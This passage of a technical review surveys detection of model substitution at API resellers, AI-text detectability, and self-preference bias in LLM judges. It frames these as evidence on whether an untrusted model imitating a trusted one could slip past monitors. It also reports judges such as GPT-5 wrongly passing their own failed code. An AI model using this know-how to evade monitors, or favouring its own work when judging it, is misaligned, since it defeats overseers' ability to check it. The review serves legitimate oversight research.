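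Their theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. For any chosen window *k*, tester size ℓ, running time and tolerance ε, training to predict the next token can produce a model against which no tester within those size and time limits has an advantage above ε. The model's size grows at most in proportion to *k*²(ℓ + *k*)/ε⁴ and does not depend on document length. The procedure tries two slightly different model sizes and succeeds with at least 90% probability.

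The proof turns a successful tester into a way to improve the model. If a tester has advantage α, making the continuations it flags less probable lowers the model's average loss per token by at least α²/(4*k*), where *k* is the window length in tokens. With a window of 100 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, a tester above the tolerance would make it possible to lower the loss by more than 0.000025. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by that much, we can conclude that no such tester exists without searching for one or knowing what it would look for.

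The theorem covers distillation if the training data consists of a trusted model's outputs. In principle, a student trained this way could fool every small monitor with a short window, even if a larger monitor could still recognise it. The theorem does not show that today's distillation achieves this, because it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The resulting network's running time may also grow exponentially with the window.

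Cao and Vempala think that imitating some kinds of text unavoidably takes a lot of computation. One example is a large number followed by its prime factors. A small tester can check that the factors are prime and multiply them, but an imitator has to find them, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers. A tester can therefore expose an imitator that lacks an ability, even if the tester is much simpler than the imitator. This method is less useful against a stronger model that imitates a weaker one, because the stronger model can already do the weaker model's tasks.

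Indistinguishability to bounded testers also limits some harms. If a small enough program could recognise a certain harm within *k* tokens, that program is one of the testers, so the imitator can cause that harm at most ε more often than the trusted model, averaged over the training documents. This is the harm bound again, restricted to harms that a bounded tester can recognise. It doesn't cover a flaw spread over a long program or a harm that takes expertise to notice. The second gap also remains, because the average is over the starts of training documents. An input that hardly ever occurs there adds almost nothing to the advantage, even if the imitator behaves completely differently on it.

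### Whether detection is impossible

Some researchers have used total variation distance (TV) to argue that nobody will be able to detect AI-written text reliably. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the best detector's AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. At a TV of 0.1, this limit is 0.595, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, calls perfect detection mathematically impossible and compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

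The claim that perfect detection is impossible is strictly true, but it matters little because a detector could still make only one mistake in a million. Perfect detection requires that no text could come from both a person and a model. A language model normally gives every token at least some probability, so it could in principle write almost anything a person could.

The stronger claim, that detectors will end up guessing, depends on AI writing becoming statistically the same as human writing. Ganie expects this because training rewards a model for predicting human text, and then uses it as a premise. But companies train their chatbots further, to be helpful and to answer in a particular manner, so matching human writing is not their only aim. Ganie also assumes, without deriving it, the proposed uncertainty relation, a trade-off between how certain authorship is and how natural the writing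 is.

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence is an assumption and offer two experiments in support. In the first, larger networks more closely matched an artificial language of three-token texts. In the second, the researchers compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting all tokens into five groups and keeping only the group labels. The larger versions came closer to the web text. But grouping tokens can hide differences, so the measured distances are lower limits on the real ones, and their fall does not show that the real distances fell.

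Newer evidence, however, suggests that detectors can reliably tell human and AI writing apart. Sadasivan and colleagues suggested that a plagiarism detector should catch more than 90% of AI texts with a false positive rate below 1%, and noted that even an 11% overlap between human and AI writing would make this impossible. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts in 24 collections and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. In those collections, where documents average about 750 words, the distance between human and AI texts must therefore be about 0.97 or more.

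Many of the collections are public and may have been in the models' training data, but accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 newer stories. The detectors have also improved quickly. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Detection is weaker when a model has rewritten or polished a person's text, sometimes changing only about 2% of the words. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised the AI's part of such texts 79% of the time.

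It is more plausible that a model's output would converge with another model's than with human writing. As Schnell points out, human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist and a schoolchild write differently. A trusted model in a fixed setup does have one, and developers can train another model on as many samples from it as they want to collect. If the imitator converged completely, on every input and in every respect, it would be safe by the harm bound. The dangerous case is convergence only on the features that the monitor measures, and the impossibility arguments apply to both cases alike.

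Garland identifies another obstacle, which would remain even if AI models stopped improving. A university does not know how each student normally writes, so its detector has to allow for every student's style. If one student's writing is a distance of 0.05 from AI text, and the university limits every student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

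The same calculation applies to a trusted model that runs with many combinations of system prompt, version and conversation history. An overseer who doesn't know which setup is in use has to allow for all of them, and the limit depends on the setup in which the trusted model is closest to the untrusted one. An operator usually knows the setup, so the limit depends only on how close the untrusted model comes to the trusted model in that setup.

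## Testing whether the claimed model is the one answering

Paid AI services are the best-measured real case of one model's output being substituted for another's, because some sellers profit from this and their customers want to detect it. The customers' software reaches the models through an API, an online interface for programs.

In these audits, the company is the deceiver, and usually nobody has tried to disguise the cheaper model. Their detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an overseer would catch a model that imitates another to get past a monitor. The false alarms are more informative because they come from variation in the genuine model's own output, which an overseer will also encounter when comparing outputs with a trusted model's reference sample.

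### What customers are actually getting

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to customers in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Some published findings about a named model may therefore describe a different one.

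The researchers then tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

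A mismatch is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. LLMmap chooses from a fixed list, so it picks a wrong name if the real model is not on it. In two of the 11 cases, it named a larger model from the same family, such as GPT-4o where the service was selling GPT-4o mini, and a seller who wanted to save money would have no reason to make that switch. But on six endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that a mismatch does not show what the operator intended.

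A match also doesn't guarantee equal performance. At all three services, "Gemini 2.5 Flash" matched the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The cause is unknown. Ordinary benchmark scores, in turn, can fail to distinguish different models. One service's "GPT-4o mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 43% on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 45%. The gap was much clearer in competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3% and GPT-4o mini scores 14%.

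Auditors have to use statistics to identify a model, because asking it its name doesn't help. Tian found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a seller's hidden instructions could make every substitute model give the advertised name.

### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the standard approach. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to both the API and a copy of the model known to be genuine, and collects ten replies to each prompt from each source. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should resemble each other as much as replies from the same set do.

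To measure resemblance, the auditor lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average overlap within the genuine set + average overlap within the API's set − 2 × average overlap between the sets

Suppose that, on average, two genuine replies agree at 12 positions, two API replies at 14, and a genuine reply and an API reply at 9. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the API were serving the claimed model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

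To test whether an MMD of 8 is too large to be due to chance, the auditor pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of these values reach 8, the auditor rejects the claim that the original two sets came from the same model.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used the test to look for watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text) and quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run). The test's median power, the share of altered models it detected, was 77.4%. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

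The researchers then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that were selling four Llama models in summer 2024, and the test rejected 11 of them. These results are now dated. A rejection means that the test found a difference in the distribution of replies, and a different model is only one possible cause. For example, one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but it may still have been Llama 3 8B with different settings.

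The test can also miss a substitute that writes much like the claimed model. On the controlled endpoints of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, it missed 19% of substitutions, more than three times as many as LLMmap did.

### Ranking one answer among many

A seller might notice someone asking an API the same question ten times, because this is unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the API, so the auditor can use ordinary requests. However, the auditor must run a genuine copy of the model and generate many reference replies to each prompt.

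The auditor scores each reply by how unlikely its tokens are under the genuine model. At each step, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A reply containing only top-ranked tokens scores 0, and a token ranked 100th adds 4.6 to the total before averaging.

The auditor then calculates where the API's reply falls among the *m* reference replies to the same prompt:

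*r* = (number of references with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / *m*

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API is serving the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the references, so over many prompts the values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. With the *n* values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

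ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

The five values 0.12, 0.28, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.93 are spread almost evenly and give an ω² of 0.02. The values 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give an ω² of 1.04, far above the 5% cut-off of about 0.46. In the second case, the genuine model assigns unusually low probability to nearly all of the API's replies.

Zhu and colleagues found that, with the same number of API requests, this test beat the MMD test in every scenario they tried, including quantised models and models with hidden instructions to ignore safety rules. Its main limitation is that the auditor needs the genuine model's probabilities for every token, which in practice restricts the test to open models. A customer buying Claude or GPT can't use it, but an operator checking that its own trusted model is answering could.

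### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models thirty times each to name a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

Bruckner collected answers like these from 165 models, using ten small tasks in four languages. The tasks included naming a colour, a city or an animal. To compare two models on one task, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions *P* and *Q*:

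JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms, so the JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The JSD between a model that always outputs 42 and a model that always outputs 47 is 1. If the second model output 42 half the time, the JSD would be 0.31.

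The distance between two halves of one model's answers, averaged over all 40 combinations of task and language, was typically 0.14, compared with 0.46 between two different models. False alarms and misses were equally common at a threshold where both rates were 7.3%. With only 16 of the 40 combinations, or about 240 one-word answers, this equal error rate was 9.5%, and the whole audit cost at most a few cents.

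A 7.3% error rate is too high to justify accusing a provider of substitution. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were serving a substitute, the test would flag 46 of them, along with 69 that were serving the claimed model. The test makes more sense as a low-effort way to choose which endpoints to examine properly.

Sending more requests makes a substitute easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used five probes, with 50 answers to each, to test 16 models in all 240 pairings where one could pose as another. In every pairing, even within the Claude and DeepSeek families, the average evidence against the substitute was clearly stronger than the evidence against the genuine model. However, the tests covered only cases where the substitute answered every request.

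### When a cheaper model answers only some requests

A seller can save money less conspicuously by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Most replies in the auditor's batch then come from the claimed model, and averaging over the batch hides the few that don't.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, an audit designed for this situation that also asks for random numbers or short random strings. Beforehand, the auditor collects answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes and trains a classifier on 179 features, such as how often each digit appears or repeats. The auditor then sets a threshold that very few genuine answers exceed and counts any answer above it as a "tell".

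The audit counts tells instead of averaging scores. Suppose 2% of the genuine model's answers are tells and 60% of the substitute's are. If 16 of 80 answers from the endpoint are tells, or 20%, the estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.31

An endpoint serving the claimed model would produce one or two tells in 80 answers, so 16 is overwhelming evidence that a different model is answering. The audit needs far more answers when the two models' tell rates are close.

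Before an audit begins, IRIS also estimates how many requests it will need. The auditor runs a small pilot to measure how quickly errors fall as answers accumulate, then uses the result to set the number of requests. At an average of about nine requests per pair of models, this method reached the desired reliability for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair received the same number of requests.

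Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested the method on mixtures built from real answers from 17 commercial and open models. When a substitute answered 30% of 80 requests, the audit detected it 85% of the time and flagged 1.7% of honest endpoints. The 85% covers only 218 of the 272 possible model pairs. The other 54 had too small a gap between their tell rates, in many cases because the two models were close relatives. Counting those 54 as misses would lower detection to 68%. An organisation whose trusted and untrusted models come from one family should probably expect their gap to be too small as well.

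### Why an honest service can fail

IRIS had very few false alarms when the honest answers and the reference answers came from the same source. But when Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one open model across different providers, the audit distinguished the providers in 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to real differences in quantisation and in the software that runs the model. A customer who used one provider as the reference for another would have wrongly concluded that somebody had switched the model.

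Bruckner saw the same thing on a larger scale. In ten of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, their answers were further apart than those of some pairs of different models. GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure service were 0.39 apart, not far below the typical distance between two unrelated models. Some of these providers may have been cheating, but an older version, quantisation or a stored reply could also explain the gap.

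Providers can change a model's output in many ways without changing the model. They can adjust the temperature, which controls how varied the model's choice of tokens is. Some also penalise repeated words, and others put their own system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every customer's request. *AgentProv* (2026) found that when providers added system prompts, two text-based tests wrongly flagged honest providers, the MMD test 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53% of the time.

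*AgentProv* proposes identifying a model by the tools it chooses to call, such as a search engine or a calculator, instead of by how it writes. The test had a false positive rate of 7% with the same kind of system prompts, and it caught the substitute in all 630 pairs of models. It suits agents, whose actions also matter more to an overseer than their prose does.

An auditor who doesn't know the provider's settings has to allow for every legitimate combination of them, which statisticians call testing a composite null hypothesis. If the auditor compares the endpoint with only one combination, honest providers using a different one will fail, but raising the threshold until every combination passes may leave the test unable to detect a substituted model.

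#### Adjusting for the settings first

*API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) addresses part of this problem. A change of settings makes all of an endpoint's replies somewhat more or less likely under the claimed model, while partial substitution adds a few replies that are very unlikely under it. The test therefore corrects for the overall shift and then counts the remaining outliers.

The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model and one reply to each of about 200 prompts. The surprise of a token, *s*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect at each step, *H*, and the variance around that, σ². For a whole reply,

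*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

If the total surprise of a reply's tokens is 62, and the expected total under the model's probabilities is 44 with a standard deviation of 5, then *z* is 3.6. These values depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know, so the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. The auditor then counts the replies with a *z* above 3.

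To set the threshold, the auditor generates genuine replies under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and finds the count that each would rarely exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the combinations, the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time in one test.

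With the full set, the audit's false positive rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. This table shows how often the audit detected a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
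| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B, a close relative | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |

On the short replies, adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests detected none of the main substitutes when they had to tolerate the same range of settings. The original tests were designed for a single known setup, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but auditors rarely know the setup.

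The second row is the worrying one for overseers, because their trusted model may well be an earlier release of the untrusted model. Even when the previous release answered a quarter of the requests, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time on long replies. The same release from a different provider was much easier to detect, so the serving setup evidently matters too.

The correction also fails if the settings fall outside the range the auditor allowed for. One honest endpoint added its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short replies and 99% on long ones.

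### False alarms in long conversations

An auditor who has copied every setting can still misjudge which model is answering, because a model's answers also depend on the conversation so far. Tian measured this effect while studying resellers who switch models partway through a conversation. Switching is profitable because software resends the whole conversation with each request, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

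A classifier can miss a substitute that takes over mid-conversation, because the substitute drifts towards the earlier model's style. Probes that ask the model to flip a coin or pick a number avoid this problem. They detected the substitutes in every session, whether or not the substitute had taken over from another model.

But the genuine models also failed the test in long conversations. Tian treated nine models in turn as the claimed model and asked each for random numbers in the middle of its own long conversation. The threshold came from fresh conversations, where it flagged about 5% of genuine sessions. In long conversations it flagged 28% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 34% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 53% for MiniMax M3 and 100% for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's most common "random digit" was 3 in fresh conversations (94% of the time) and 7 after a long conversation (77%).

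The MMD test did even worse. When the reference samples came from fresh conversations and the test samples came from long ones, it rejected each of the nine genuine models between 55% and 100% of the time. When both samples came from fresh conversations, it rejected them between 1% and 11% of the time. The replies in long conversations did have a different distribution, but because of the conversation rather than a change of model.

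Questions about obscure facts, such as boiling points and the heights of mountains, worked better. A method called KBF uses questions near the limit of what the claimed model can reliably answer, and allows for variation in the model's own answers. Tian's simplified version flagged 3% of genuine long sessions and 97% of sessions with a substitute. These results cover only two claimed models. The method didn't work on a third, OLMo, which gave too few stable answers.

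Most other probes are also weak because a seller can recognise them and let the genuine model answer. Bruckner expects auditors to stay ahead by rewording them, but Tian found that a simple classifier could recognise 98% of probes of familiar kinds while mistaking only 1% of ordinary requests for probes.

### Ranking a reply among answers to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, gives the reference sample the same history as the reply under test. At each turn that the auditor checks, the auditor sends the whole conversation so far, including the seller's earlier replies, to the official version of the claimed model and collects *m* answers. A classifier then scores the seller's reply and the official answers by how much each resembles the claimed model's writing. The rank of the seller's reply is

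*u* = [number of official answers with a lower score + *V* × (number with the same score + 1)] / (*m* + 1)

*V* is a random number between 0 and 1. A small *u* means the seller's reply is less like the claimed model than the claimed model's own answers are.

If the seller is honest and uses the same settings, the seller's reply and the official answers are all draws from one distribution, so the reply is equally likely to take any place in the order. With four official answers, there are five places, each with probability 1/5. Adding *V* spreads the rank evenly within its fifth, which makes *u* uniform between 0 and 1.

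This argument holds even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier makes the test miss more substitutes, but it can't raise the false positive rate. The auditor also doesn't have to worry about drift, because the official answers drift along with the conversation.

One turn is not enough with so few official answers. Even if a reply always came last, its *u* would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so it would fall below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore combines several turns with Fisher's method. For *k* turns, the statistic is −2 Σ ln *u*, which follows a chi-square distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom if the seller is honest. Cut-offs for this distribution are published.

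Here is an example with four turns and four official answers per turn.

| Turn | Official answers scoring lower | *V* (rounded) | *u* | −2 ln *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Total | | | | 16.7 |

The 5% cut-off for eight degrees of freedom is 15.5, so the auditor rejects the session. None of the four ranks alone would have been enough to reject it. An honest seller's reply would come last in all four turns only once in 625 sessions.

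The result also depends partly on chance, through *V*. If all four ranks had been just under 0.20, the total would have been 12.9 and the session would have passed, even though the seller's reply still came last in every turn. A session in which the reply comes last in all four turns fails about 96% of the time.

#### How well it works

Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 160 honest sessions and 240 in which a substitute model took over after the fourth turn. After four checked turns, the false positive rate was 0.056, close to the intended 0.05, and the detection rate was 0.81. The next table compares LINEUP with a fixed threshold on the same classifier's scores. Tian set that threshold using honest sessions from the same time and with the same settings. An auditor would seldom have such sessions.

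| Claimed model | Model answering | Flagged by LINEUP | Flagged by fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same (honest) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | The same (honest) | 5% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 97% |
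| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 57% | 42% |

LINEUP's detection rate is not much better than the fixed threshold's, but it controls false alarms without needing honest sessions for calibration. It also works better with a weak classifier. With one based on words and character sequences, LINEUP detected 75% of the substitutes, while the fixed threshold detected 55%.

Changing the statistic can improve detection considerably. Tian replaced the rank with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) calculated from the classifier's internal representation of each text, still using official answers to the same history. This caught every substitute after four turns, with a 5% false positive rate. Tian ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

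Sellers who replace only some replies remain hard to catch. In tests with open models and eight official answers per turn, LINEUP needed eight checked turns to catch every seller who replaced all the later replies. It caught 78% to 79% of sellers who replaced each reply with a probability of one half, and about 35% when the probability was one quarter.

A seller who knows the scoring rule can lower the detection rate somewhat. Keeping the rule private or using more than one statistic restores it.

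The tester has to collect the official answers soon after the seller's replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test rejected three of 24 honest sessions. Tian blames the delay, since companies update their models and software. Chance is also a possible explanation, because a test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest sessions would reject three or more out of 24 about 12% of the time. Either way, collecting the answers promptly is a cheap precaution. Four turns took 16 official answers, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

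An overseer with access to both models could run the same test on a conversation whose log is missing or in doubt, using the trusted model for the official answers. The trusted model would have to run with the settings in force when the conversation took place. A low rank would be good evidence that another model wrote the replies, but an ordinary rank would be weaker evidence that the trusted model did, because an imitator only has to match the trusted model on whatever the classifier measures.

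There is little evidence on how well these tests work for coding agents, the most common use of resold models. Tian tried LINEUP on open models given a long system prompt and a set of tools. It flagged 3% to 6% of sessions where the claimed model answered and 81% to 93% of sessions where a different model did. But the tools never ran, and only 1% of the replies tried to call one.

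## When the monitor is itself a language model

A language model acting as a monitor might judge a text leniently because it recognises the text as its own, which researchers call self-recognition. It might instead rate text like its own more highly, which they call self-preference. Or it might miss a fault because it would have made the same mistake.

An untrusted model that copied a trusted model's style could benefit if the monitor recognizes that style or prefers it. If the monitor and the untrusted model share the same mistakes, the monitor can miss faults whatever the style, so that problem needs a different remedy. Most of the evidence on recognition, preference and shared mistakes comes from AI judges that grade other models' answers, rather than from monitors that look for harm.

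### Recognising its own text

A model does not remember what it wrote in earlier conversations. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, therefore defines self-recognition as a model identifying its own text from statistical patterns rather than from memory.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew attention to the subject. All three models tested could tell their own text from other sources' more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and further training made recognition nearly perfect. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred it, which suggested that models favour such text because it is theirs.

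Later results conflict with this. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 2,000 texts and then asked each model whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, while a model that always said no would score 90%. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

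Part of the conflict comes from models judging quality when asked about authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they thought best, regardless of who wrote it. Such a model will seem to recognise itself whenever it prefers its own answer. In a similar result from Bai and colleagues, 97.7% of the guesses on the longer texts named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with those names.

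Training and prompting also affect how well a model recognises its own text. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in a range of tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. Some models are also reluctant to claim a text as their own. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. The newest models may do better, since the best performers in tests by Desai and colleagues recognised nearly all of their own lab's texts, though they also claimed many texts from elsewhere.

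A model can also react differently to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, or how uncertain a model is about what comes next. Chat-trained models were less uncertain after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both models had written in the same persona, as a pirate or as a scientist.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise news articles in a sentence or two. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads, to separate its summaries from human ones. The classifiers were right between 97.7% and 99.9% of the time.

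That is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it sounds, because the other author was always human. When Ardoin and colleagues gave the Llama 3.1 8B classifier summaries by Ministral, a model from another company, it distinguished them from human summaries 98.7% of the time. So it accepted Ministral's text as readily as Llama's own. The Ministral classifier was more selective, with 77% to 81% accuracy on Llama summaries. But if half of the test summaries were human, it still accepted more than half of the Llama ones. These classifiers seem to have learned mainly what AI text looks like, so an untrusted model would pass as "self" without any imitation.

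### Preferring it, once quality is taken into account

A judge's own answers may be better than the others, so preferring them is not necessarily bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' true quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also point out that a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and will then often choose its own bad answer by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally bad answer to the same question, and counted only the judge's extra support for its own answer as self-preference.

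| Judge and task | How often it chose its own worse answer | Excess over other models' equally poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. The remaining self-preference was often largest in the larger models. In a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own.

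Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 newer judges on criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a particular test. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say wrongly that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. The gap remained large when Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard for all 12 judges to assess.

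Blind spots, rather than favouritism, could produce much of the 20-fold figure. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on these tests, so it could spot most of the bugs in other models' programs. But its own failed programs contain the bugs it missed while writing them, and it would tend to miss those again even if it had no preference for its own work. The control for difficulty doesn't remove this effect, because it averages over all the judges and doesn't measure what is hard for GPT-5 in particular. Roytburg and colleagues come closer to removing it by using other models' failures on the same questions, but they tested older models.

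### Familiar wording, presentation and order

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. It used four families of open models, and no model judged its own answers. The judge from the Yi family gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support in head-to-head comparisons, while the other three judges gave them only 42.1%. The Yi judge had therefore raised a weak candidate by 7.6 percentage points, although its scores alone looked impartial because it gave the other families' answers about the same support.

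Comparing judges on the same candidate in this way showed a bias in all four families, averaging 6.7 points. The bias did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, though the two people whose labels they used agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the items.

Much of the bias was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. A judge's typical probability per token was about 0.50 for its own family's answers and 0.25 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and output length.

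If predictability does matter, it matters most when the trusted model is also the monitor, which is a common way to use one. The trusted model assigns high probability to text that successfully imitates it, so the monitor would be judging the kind of text that is most predictable to it. The likely size of the effect is unknown. A 6.7-point advantage between two ordinary answers is weak evidence of whether a judge would overlook a security hole, and none of these experiments measured how many faults a judge missed when another model imitated it.

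Other evidence suggests that judges respond to style as well as substance. In medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. But the reference was a vote among five other models, so it may also have been biased.

The order of the answers had an even larger effect than family in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues. When they swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Pairwise verdicts from such judges are unreliable unless someone runs each comparison in both orders, and if the verdict then reverses, the comparison is only a tie.

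### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency, a measure by Geirhos and colleagues, compares which questions two test-takers fail and treats any two wrong answers to a question as agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) modified it to count two models as agreeing only when they give the same answer, and called the new measure chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

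For each multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. If one model is split 70–30 between two options and the other is split 60–40 the same way, the sum is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*_obs. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, the agreement expected by chance is

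*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

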